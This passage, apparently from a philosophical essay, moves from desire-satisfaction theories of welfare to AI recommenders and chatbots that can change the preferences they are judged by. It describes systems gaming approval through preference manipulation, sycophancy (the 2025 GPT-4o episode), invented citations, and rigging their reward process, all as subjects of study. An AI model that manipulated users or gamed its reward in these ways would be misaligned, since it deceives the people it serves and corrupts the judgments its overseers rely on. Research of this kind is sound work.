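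Or he may still want it but have spent money he needed. Suppose his desire for the gadget has a strength of 4, and buying it frustrates three other desires with a strength of 2 each. If he buys it, his total is $4-6=-2$. If he does not, it is $6-4=2$. The purchase makes him worse off even though it satisfies a desire. Heathwood gives a similar answer to the complaint that such a desire conflicts with a person's "true self". He thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

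But if he is glad when the gadget arrives, can afford it and stays satisfied with it, Heathwood says it has made him better off. An objectionable origin is "not on its own enough" to make a desire defective. This is close to Hayek's view of learned wants, but Heathwood applies it even to desires produced by brainwashing.

On Heathwood's theory, whether Martin benefits from cola depends on why he wants it. If he wants the taste for its own sake, he benefits from getting it. If he wants cola only as a way to feel young, he benefits only if he does feel young. The woman who bought mouthwash in order to marry gained nothing from it if it made no difference to her prospects. So even on this generous theory, satisfying a want that advertisers created does not always benefit the person who has it.

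The strongest objection comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines offering to improve your life by giving you an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy the desire at once. Otherwise your life will go on as before. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, Heathwood's formula adds 3,650 to your welfare in a year, but hardly anyone would think the drug had done them any good.

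Heathwood mentions the case in a note, as perhaps another kind of artificial arousal, but does not discuss it. His replies about the Flowbee do not help here, because you still want the injection when you get it, and getting it does not keep you from anything else you want. You might also want not to be an addict, but under the theory that would be one frustrated desire outweighed by a stronger satisfied one.

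Galbraith's man with the demons is in a similar position once he starts to cultivate them himself. Heathwood's formula implies that he should acquire more demons and more goods, as long as he can keep the demons supplied. This is hard to believe, which suggests that satisfying a want doesn't always make up for having created it.

Parfit answered by counting only global desires, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so satisfying it every morning does not benefit them. Paul prefers the life in which he learned to love poetry, so the lessons benefited him. But if Lippke is right, advertising most deeply affects people's ideas of how to live. A theory that counts only global desires would then rely on the desires that advertisers have done most to shape.

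A defender of Heathwood could instead count only desires for things that attract a person. Parfit's addict is driven to take the drug but finds nothing appealing in it, while Paul delights in poems and Martin looks forward to his cola. This restriction handles the drug case well, but it helps less with a case in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, about a man who loves his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that will remove these attachments and leave him wanting only to learn about the world, which he will do happily. The pill would raise his lifetime well-being, but many people would refuse it.

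Heathwood could reply that people care about more than welfare. He says that people who satisfy degrading or pointless desires may have lives high in welfare but low in dignity or achievement. People may also value control over their own desires separately from welfare. Crisp argues that you would not let him run your life even if he could give you more of everything else you value. Heathwood himself thinks his theory is probably false, but because of a different objection, about desires for things remote from a person's own life.

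Martin may therefore be better off when he gets his cola, even if advertisers wronged him by manipulating him. In that case, a tax that made him give it up would leave him worse off, and Galbraith could not dismiss that loss by pointing to the commercials. A ban on the commercials, by contrast, would leave Martin his cola and stop the company from manipulating anyone else in the same way. Some people would then never acquire the taste. Heathwood's formula implies that they would miss out on a benefit, but they would have no unsatisfied want for cola.

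## How a system judged by approval can change its judges

The company that sold Martin his cola could see whether total sales rose after a year of commercials, but not whether the young people on the beach had any effect on him. A video site or a chatbot can record how each person responds and change what it shows that person next. The firms that run these systems also judge them by these responses. If using a system changes what people like, the system helps to form the approval that counts as its success, much as Galbraith's producers helped to form the wants that justified their output.

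### Clicks, ratings and comparisons

Recommender systems choose which films, songs, posts or products to show each person. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains the usual methods. One is to recommend what people with similar histories liked. Another is to train a model on past clicks to estimate how likely a person is to click on each item, and then show the likeliest items first. Developers could use ratings instead of clicks, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that many have dropped ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

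Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT also use comparisons. They show two answers to an evaluator, a person whose approval they use to score or train the system, and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give every answer a score $r$, so that the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches the evaluators' choices as closely as possible. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If one is a point ahead, it wins about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Some evaluators do this for pay, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

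These methods treat approval as a fact about the person, just as economists in 1958 treated wants as given. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticize most research on fitting AI systems to human preferences for this assumption, arguing that people partly form their preferences by using the systems.

If developers score a system on one click at a time, it gains nothing by changing anybody's taste for later. But they can also train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which they add up its rewards over many steps:

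$$G = R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, perhaps a click, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the system can gain by showing a person something he doesn't much like today, if that makes him click more next month. It can raise its total reward by serving the tastes he already has or by giving him new ones that it can serve better.

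### Five ornate essays

Suppose a system writes essays, and its readers approve of plain ones at a rate of 0.7 and ornate ones at 0.5. Once they have read five ornate essays, they approve of ornate ones at 0.9. Over $T$ essays, always writing plainly earns $0.7T$. Always writing ornately earns

$$2.5+0.9(T-5)$$

if there are at least five essays. The two totals are equal at ten essays, and ornate writing wins after that. The first five essays cost the system a point of approval, 0.2 each, and it earns the point back over the next five. After twenty essays it has 16 points, compared with 14 for plain writing.

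If later approval counts for less, ornate writing may never catch up. With no fixed last essay, it wins only if $\gamma^5$ is more than a half, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.87.

The system can find this out without a theory of taste if it writes several ornate essays in a row for the same readers, by accident or as an experiment, and is scored long enough for their later approval to count toward its total. A system that looks only one essay ahead would try an ornate essay, score 0.5 and go back to plain ones. But if a fashionable novelist gave its readers a taste for ornate prose, such a system would switch to ornate essays, and might then sustain that taste.

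The score doesn't show whether the readers' taste has improved. They may have learned to follow long sentences and now notice things they used to miss, like the opera-goer in Stigler and Becker's theory, in which case they would still approve of plain essays at 0.7. Or they may have lost patience with plain prose and would approve of it at only 0.3. The system earns 16 points in either case, and because it no longer writes plain essays, its records don't show which happened.

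Simulations show that a program can learn this kind of strategy. Sparr describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple learning system came to tamper with its simulated users' preferences. They built in the assumption that people become more polarised when they see opposing views. Sparr went further in his own simulation and deliberately rewarded some systems for moving users' opinions. He wrote that he was not trying to prove that such manipulation happens now, or even that it is possible with current methods. Simulated users change however the programmer decides, so experiments are needed to find out whether real people change in the same way.

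### Flattery and deception

An assistant can also raise its approval without changing anyone's taste. If readers enjoy praise, it can begin each essay by telling them they asked a good question. It can also invent a citation to make the essay look better researched than it is. A reader who looked up the citation would withdraw his approval, because he still wants a well-researched essay. But a reader who has come to love ornate prose has not been misled about the essay in this way, and he could learn how he acquired the taste and still have it.

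In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the model agreed with users and praised them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. People already liked praise, so the episode can be explained without a change in their tastes. Some of the flattery was probably also deceptive, since telling a man that his bad business plan is brilliant misleads him about the plan.

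Prolonged flattery may change people's tastes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such an effect in its title, and its studies include a three-week trial with twelve sessions. If a chatbot that always agrees makes friends seem like hard work, it has changed what its users want as well as satisfying their existing wish for praise.

### Five minutes with a chatbot, or a month

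The best evidence on whether assistants change the preferences of the people they serve concerns people's preference for the assistants themselves. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of people's choices, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

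Most of this gap came from people moving away from AI rather than towards it. In the paper's counts for the 944 people in this analysis, about 68 per cent of the AI group had chosen the AI in the first place, and that share rose by only about two points. In the other group, the share choosing AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5. The comparison is rough because the two questions described the human partner a little differently, but a conversation with a stranger seems to have changed more minds than a conversation with a chatbot.

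People also changed their beliefs. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a person found people less judgmental than they had expected. So they may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and learned more about where to find one. In that case their later preference is better informed, as it is for Steedman's sunbathers, who learn which cream works.

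Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both.

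| Conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

A month of non-personal conversation had almost no effect, so using a chatbot every day does not seem to be enough on its own to produce one. This result fits the idea that people were learning, since someone who asks ChatGPT only about non-personal matters finds out little about how it responds to grief. The result would also fit a growing attachment.

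The trial's three groups were rather different at the start despite random assignment, and 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were not in the final sample. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, the personal and open-ended groups still moved further towards AI. The trial also recorded only what people said they would do. People whose chatbot often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end, but the researchers did not assign the validation at random, and unhappy people may both receive more of it and have fewer friends to turn to.

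Other preferences may change only briefly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested three systems built on language models and reported that people gave more weight to personal values just after a conversation, although the systems had neither mentioned values nor argued for any. The shift had receded by the next task. But even a brief shift can affect a system's score, because people often rate an answer as soon as they have read it.

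Approval can also rise because people get used to a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot over several sessions and came to find it more competent and useful and to feel closer to it. This happened in every group, regardless of how the researchers had personalised the chatbot. A developer who had tested only one version might have attributed the rising ratings to the personalisation.

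### Feeds that people switched on and off

Most field experiments on recommenders measure political attitudes, which are not quite tastes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one by Gauthier and others on X, formerly Twitter. They randomly assigned active users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and their opinions became more conservative, but people who switched away from it did not move back to a comparable degree. Neither switch affected partisanship or how much people disliked the other side.

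These opinions did not simply reverse when the feed changed, much as Duesenberry had said that consumption does not simply reverse when income falls. But the cause may be partly external to the users. They began to follow conservative activists while they had the algorithm's feed and kept following them afterwards, so they continued to see the activists' posts.

*Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that earlier experiments, published in 2023, found no reduction in polarised opinions when researchers changed Facebook and Instagram feeds to show people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that such null results are hard to interpret because the posts participants saw still depended largely on other people, who had the ordinary feed. Changing the feed for everyone might have had a different effect.

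Designers can also rank posts to change attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 social media users in 2024. It reports that ranking can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. If so, a ranking system can influence what people think without losing the clicks its owner judges it by.

Even a lasting change in behaviour does not prove that tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses and kept showing them different posts after the campaign ended, which made the platform more engaging. Some of those users may have liked such posts all along without the recommender detecting it until the campaign.

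So there is reasonable evidence that using these systems can shift some preferences and opinions, sometimes by about ten percentage points. Much less is known about whether a system has raised its own score by changing tastes, as in the essay example. In the 28-day trial, for instance, Shi and colleagues measured how ChatGPT affected people's preferences, but not whether OpenAI's training had rewarded it for doing so.

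### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that only adults on the Free and Go plans would see them. OpenAI matched the ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. It said that it would label them clearly, that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers could not read people's chats. During the test it kept ads away from the topics of health and politics.

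By August the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is still less than a dollar a year per weekly user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the October totals as 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

Google had moved more slowly. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, reported that in October Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine, as one reason for slower growth in search revenue. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found in December that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to bring advertisements to its Gemini chatbot. The plan was to base the advertisements on clues from several messages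 in a conversation.

Many of these advertisements probably create no wants. In OpenAI's own example, a person who asks about recipes sees an advertisement for a meal kit, and that person already wanted dinner. But OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria". The woman looking for a winter coat might ask it what makes a good coat before she has any view about wool. The answer may shape what she wants even if no advertiser has influenced it, and the advertisement reaches her while she is deciding.

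The copywriters who sold Listerine had to write one story for millions of readers. Suppose there are ten stories and each would persuade a different tenth of the public. An advertiser who can run only one persuades a tenth, while a system that finds out which story works on each person could in principle persuade everyone. No real system comes close, and each wrong guess may put people off, but the example shows why weak effects from television advertising do not prove that personalised advertising is weak too.

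A chatbot company can also see more of what happens next. OpenAI says that advertisers bid for clicks or outcomes in most campaigns, and its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced further ways to measure results. OpenAI was also testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that people can talk to after clicking the sponsoring business's advertisement. Unlike a magazine advertisement, which is the same for every reader, a sponsored agent can answer a sceptical person's objections.

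Advertisers with more data may still not know what their advertisements do. OpenAI mentions an online shop that took in three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements. Some of those buyers may have been about to buy anyway, like the coffee drinkers who had just run out. And if the shop kept only 30 cents of each dollar in sales, as Shapiro and colleagues assumed for packaged goods, it lost money even if the advertisements caused every sale.

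### Hayek's conditions in 2026

Hayek argued that no producer could determine anyone's wants, because producers have rivals, other things also influence people, consumers learn from one another, and each consumer can still choose. In late 2026 these conditions still broadly held for users of chatbots and recommenders, but some of them restrained the systems less than they had restrained a shopkeeper in 1961.

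Chatbots have rivals. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini has more than a billion a month. The essay example shows how rivalry can help. If readers have more than about a 13 per cent chance of leaving after each essay, always writing ornately is no longer worthwhile, because too few stay long enough to reward it. A rival that also writes ornately could even win readers over once they have acquired the taste, without having to write the five unpopular essays itself.

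Competition helps less when switching is hard, as it may be for someone whose chatbot can draw on a year of his conversations. It also does little if all the competitors push in the same direction. Firms that train their assistants on similar kinds of approval may all teach people to expect flattery without planning to, just as the restaurants on one street may together get people into the habit of eating out.

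Other influences still seem strong. Seven weeks of a different feed on X did not measurably change party loyalty, and the shift in values after a conversation soon faded. But an assistant can displace some of these influences. In the 28-day trial, the share of the personal group who would take a personal problem to another person fell by ten points. If participants act as they said they would, they will hear a little less from friends who might have disagreed with the chatbot.

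Hayek put most weight on what consumers learn from one another. The woman who wants a coat can see what her colleagues wear, but not what their chatbots told them. If hers has been steering her towards expensive wool, she can't easily notice that it treats her differently. On social media she can see what other people say, but the recommender selects whose posts she sees. Recommenders may also make people's purchases more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study, reports that live experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations broaden or narrow what each person consumes. Some earlier research found that each person explored more while overall demand concentrated on fewer items.

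People can still refuse. A ChatGPT user can dismiss an advertisement, pay for an ad-free plan, or accept fewer free messages a day in exchange for no ads. X users can switch off the algorithmic feed, though the experiment suggests that this does not undo its earlier effect on their opinions. A reader of the ornate essays can ask for a plain one, but he will judge it by his current taste. If he has lost patience with plain prose, he will probably not ask for another.

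## Whose tastes should score a system that changes tastes

If a system teaches a reader to love ornate essays, she will approve of it afterwards, though she might have objected beforehand. Dixit and Norman met the same difficulty when they judged advertising by people's tastes before and after a campaign. For AI systems, much of the formal work goes back to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It proposed that designers, before releasing a recommender, estimate how it would change users' preferences and train it to avoid the worrying changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight standards for scoring a system that can change its users, and found a weakness in every one.

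Two imaginary apps can help test the standards. In both cases, Irene reads one short piece on her phone every evening for thirty evenings. In the first, the app is a poetry tutor. She initially gives light verse 6 out of 10 and difficult poems 3, but after ten evenings of difficult poems with good notes, she gives difficult poems 9. In the second, the app publishes stories. She initially gives 6 to stories by good writers and 3 to automatically generated filler that costs the app almost nothing. After ten evenings of filler, she gives filler 9. Her ratings of light verse and of the good writers' stories stay at 6 throughout.

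| Which tastes count | Total if the app gives her what she first liked | Total if the app changes her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 180 | 90 |
| Her tastes each evening | 180 | 210 |
| Her tastes at the end | 180 | 270 |

Most people would approve of the tutor and object to the story app, but the two apps have identical ratings, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues noticed in 2024 that, in their own examples, a different story around the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone may not show which standard is correct.

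### Her tastes at the start

The simplest rule is to keep using the tastes Irene had before the app did anything. In simplified form, the score is

$$U_{\text{start}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the piece she gets on evening $t$, $H$ is the number of evenings, $\theta_0$ is her state of mind at the start, and $R_{\theta_0}$ is the rating she would give in that state.

By this rule, each difficult poem still counts as a 3 after she has come to love difficult poems. The tutor earns 90 points when it could have earned 180 with light verse, so it should never have taught her anything. The story app fails too, which seems right, but anyone who teaches a taste would fail for the same reason. The rule is Braithwaite's standard for advertising, and Hayek's point about the poetry teacher counts against it here too.

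Developers can end up with this rule without meaning to, by building a model of what a person likes and then training a system to please that fixed model. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when the developers record his preferences. The chatbot would encourage those habits, even if he was about to question them. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because the chatbot may have entrenched the habits by then.

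Scoring by initial tastes doesn't even stop a system from changing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system scored by his initial tastes would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though his preferences would have changed and he would be miserable.

### Her tastes when she judges

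Developers can instead count each evening by Irene's tastes on that evening, or count all thirty by her tastes at the end:

$$U_{\text{each evening}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(a_t),\qquad U_{\text{end}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

Both apps pass under either rule. If each evening counts separately, changing her taste gives a higher total score after the twentieth evening, much as ornate writing did after ten essays. If only her final tastes count, changing her taste gives a higher total even if she stops after ten evenings, because she now rates those ten pieces at 9 each.

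Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained on clicks over a long period come close to the first rule. The usual method of training assistants on people's comparisons comes closer to the second, they say, since evaluators judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues call the second rule a "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores what the person thought beforehand.

Making an app plan only one evening ahead would remove its reason to change her taste, but this limit would stop the tutor as well as the story app. It would also encourage clickbait, which gets a click at once but loses readers' trust in the site later. Carroll and colleagues therefore found that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

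One reason to prefer later tastes is that people learn. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on AI systems that learn from people's unstable moral judgements, suggests that later decisions should count if they reflect well-formed preferences. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that when people's values really change, their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. As with the ornate essays, Irene's ratings would be the same whether or not her new tastes were better informed.

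*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) comes close to Galbraith's circularity argument. It holds that purchases and engagement are not independent evidence of welfare if an AI system can shape the preferences behind them. Other measures of well-being become more necessary as that influence grows.

A more cautious rule would use all the tastes at once. Carroll and colleagues call a system unambiguously desirable if every set of tastes the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

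$$EU_\theta(\text{system})\ge EU_\theta(\text{nothing})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total that a person with tastes $\theta$ would expect. Among the systems that pass, designers would choose one they could not make better, judged by some tastes, without making it worse, judged by others. This extends the rule that approves an advertising campaign only if it is a gain judged by both the old and the new tastes.

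If doing nothing means that Irene keeps reading what she likes, both apps fail, because by her first tastes they score 90 points instead of 180. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. But a gentler tutor could pass by starting with difficult poems that Irene already rates at 6. She would then lose nothing by her first tastes and gain a good deal by her later ones. The story app could also pass if its first filler were as good as the stories it replaced, but then it would probably no longer be so cheap.

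### The tastes she would have had anyway

"Doing nothing" is one example of a baseline, a policy that designers compare the system with. Another standard scores the app by the tastes Irene would have had under the baseline:

$$U_{\text{baseline}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t^{\text{base}}}(a_t)$$

Her tastes can still change under this rule, but the app gets no credit for changing them itself.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as their baseline and called the changes in taste under it "natural preference shifts". They measured a system's influence by how much more people like what it gives them than they would have liked it with their baseline tastes. For each of Irene's apps this is $210-90=120$ points, if her tastes would otherwise have stayed the same.

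They then trained a recommender to maximise a mixture of three scores,

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

where $\hat r(u)$ is the value of the chosen items to someone with preferences $u$. The three sets of preferences are the person's current ones, the initial ones, and those the random recommender would have produced. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ made all three count equally.

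| Average score in the simulation | Ordinary recommender | Recommender trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under the random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The new recommender gave up about 30 per cent of engagement but did far better on the other two scores. The method can therefore restrain a recommender with a moderate loss of engagement, at least with simulated users. The result doesn't show that the users were better off, because the recommender was trained to raise the total of these scores. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that the ordinary recommender would gain by changing users' tastes.

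Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so they also tried estimating them from past choices. A recommender they trained on simulated users built from these estimates still totalled 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an ordinary one trained the same way.

The test's weak point is its baseline, the random recommender. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, called the reasoning promising but the execution "lacking". Suppose most of what Irene could read online is filler. A random selection might then give her a taste for filler too, and the story app would pass because her tastes would have changed in the same way without it. The tutor would fail, because a random selection would hardly teach her to read difficult poems, but it would pass if the baseline were an evening class with a good teacher.

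A designer can use facts to work out what Irene would have liked under each baseline, but not to decide which of these Irenes should judge the app. Choosing the random feed means treating whatever happens to be online as a normal influence and the app as an interference, while choosing the evening class means assuming that learning poetry is a normal part of growing up. The designer can't easily avoid the choice by using an Irene whom nobody had influenced, because Hayek's argument implies that she would want little besides food, shelter and sex.

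Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on culture and context. They suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some cases and a human tutor in education. These baselines give the expected verdicts on Irene's apps, but only because the designer has already decided that poetry counts as education and filler does not. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences encode harm, as with discrimination or addiction. An app that helps a smoker lose his craving is useful because it departs from what would otherwise happen.

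### A limit on how far tastes may move

Kanwal and Tran propose to let a system change people's preferences within limits. They compare a person's average preferences at time $t$ under the system, $\pi$, with those under a baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance. The system must then satisfy two conditions:

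$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ is a budget for the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at any one time.

Suppose the baseline leaves Irene's tastes unchanged, and distance is the change in her rating. Under either app, the distance is 6 points on each of the last twenty evenings, for a total of 120. A budget of 100 rules out both apps, while a budget of 150 allows both as long as $\delta_{\max}$ is at least 6. The limits restrict how much an app may change her tastes, which is useful if nobody knows whether the change is good, but they apply equally to a lesson and a bad habit.

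The formulas also have odd consequences. Because the budget counts the gap again every evening, a lasting change uses more of it than a brief one. Irene's love of difficult poems would use 2,130 points if it lasted the rest of the year, while an equally strong craving that lasted a weekend would use 12. The second condition is supposed to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could reach the limit overnight. To control speed, a designer would have to limit how much the gap changes from one evening to the next.

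Using averages creates another problem. A system that was equally likely to make Irene love or hate difficult poetry might leave her average taste unchanged, and the formula would then record no influence. Designers could correct all of these faults, and Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch.

They combine the limit with four other conditions. One is that the person endorses the result from the standpoint of her final preferences, and both apps would meet it. Another is that the system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. A third is that the system must keep her options open when it is uncertain what she wants. This third condition could count against the story app if a month of filler had made it hard for Irene to concentrate on anything longer. Her ratings would not reveal this, so someone would have to test her.

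Irene could also set her own limit on how far her tastes drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who cuts down on recommended posts when her opinion has drifted further than she likes. On a scale from −1 to 1, if she starts at 0.2 and tolerates a drift of 0.1, posts that pull her opinion upwards cannot make it settle above 0.3. In the social network that *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models, a person who adjusts this way limits her drift better than one who follows a fixed policy, provided everyone else is passive. A real person would first have to notice that she was drifting. But she could choose a wide limit for poetry and a narrow one for filler, which no formula based on her ratings could do.

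### What she wants to want

Irene can have preferences about her own tastes. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A meta-preference, such as a wish to enjoy difficult poetry, is much like one of Frankfurt's second-order desires. A preference-change preference is about how her tastes change, such as a wish to learn from teachers but not from hidden messages.

Ashton and Franklin argue that only people's preferences about their own preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that protected his present tastes would never show him a mushroom recipe, which would leave him with a preference he doesn't want.

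In 2024, Carroll and colleagues noted that their formulas could express such preferences only indirectly, and suggested letting people rate the change from one set of tastes to another. A simple version adds this rating, $M$, to the evening scores:

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(a_t)+M_{\theta_0}(\theta_0\to\theta_H)$$

Suppose that at the start Irene would give 20 points to becoming a reader of difficult poetry and −60 to becoming a reader of filler. The tutor then scores 230, giving her what she already liked scores 180, and the story app scores 150. This is the first rule that ranks the tutor above giving her what she already liked, and the story app below it, without anyone else deciding which taste is better.

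Designers would have to ask Irene for these numbers, because they can't infer them from what she reads. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines watching a video for twelve seconds. He may like such videos, think them a waste of time, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him, and the recommender records the same twelve seconds in each case. He also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. 78 per cent set binding limits without being paid to, and kept them into the final weeks. Their clicks alone would not have shown that they wanted to use their phones less.

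Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item might change them and ask whether they mind, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender would have to predict the change, and people would soon tire of answering.

The larger difficulty is that many people have no view. If Irene has never thought about difficult poetry or filler, $M$ is zero for both and both apps pass again. If she is like Hayek's pupil and only wants the lesson to end, $M$ is negative and the tutor may fail. Her view may also be incomplete. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending works with lesbian and bisexual themes to her. A questionnaire completed before then would have missed something important about what House wanted.

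We could instead ask what Irene would want if she were calm and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues point out that this also relies on a meta-preference, since some people believe their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

A system could also influence meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin admit. The story app might spend the first week persuading Irene that filler is a healthy way to relax, then ask her permission. Using her initial wishes would prevent this, but would also hold her to them if she later had good reason to change them.

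Christman's test looks back at how a want formed, and researchers have tried something similar with real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for deciding whether an AI assistant distorted a user's values or helped to develop them. Signs of distortion include a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position or resenting having deferred to the AI, but the user must also connect the regret to something the AI said or did. This method avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it detects only influence that people come to regret, so it would miss Irene if she is content with her filler.

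### Judges the system has not influenced

Developers can avoid relying on Irene's changed tastes by asking someone else. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions under which a system has no influence over the standard it learns. In their example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent. Becoming a banker would earn the child 10 points and becoming a doctor only 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

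The story app could rig its score in much the same way without changing anyone's taste. If readers who hate filler leave in the first week, the app's ratings come from those who stayed.

Under the stricter condition, a process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where $R$ is a possible standard, $h$ is everything the system has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible state of the world. What the system does can help it find out which world it is in, but it can't alter which standard is right in that world. If the child's parents always agree, for example, it makes no difference which of them the child asks.

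Preventing the system from shifting the odds between its possible goals isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. Normally its goal is to win, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so by their definition the process is not riggable. But the program will swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess than to win.

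One way to meet the stricter condition is to score the system by the preferences people would have had if they had never encountered it. According to Ashton and Franklin, Everitt and others showed that this removes a recommender's incentive to manipulate preferences. But these preferences are another baseline, and by that standard the tutor fails if Irene would never have learned to like difficult poems without it.

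A more practical method is to keep some judges away from the system until the end. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that developers should not use the same learned judge to train a robot and to evaluate it, because training may exploit the judge's errors. It recommends independent judges, different sensors or a sample of human ratings. People who have used an app for a month are like the learned judge, though the app may have exploited their tastes rather than their errors.

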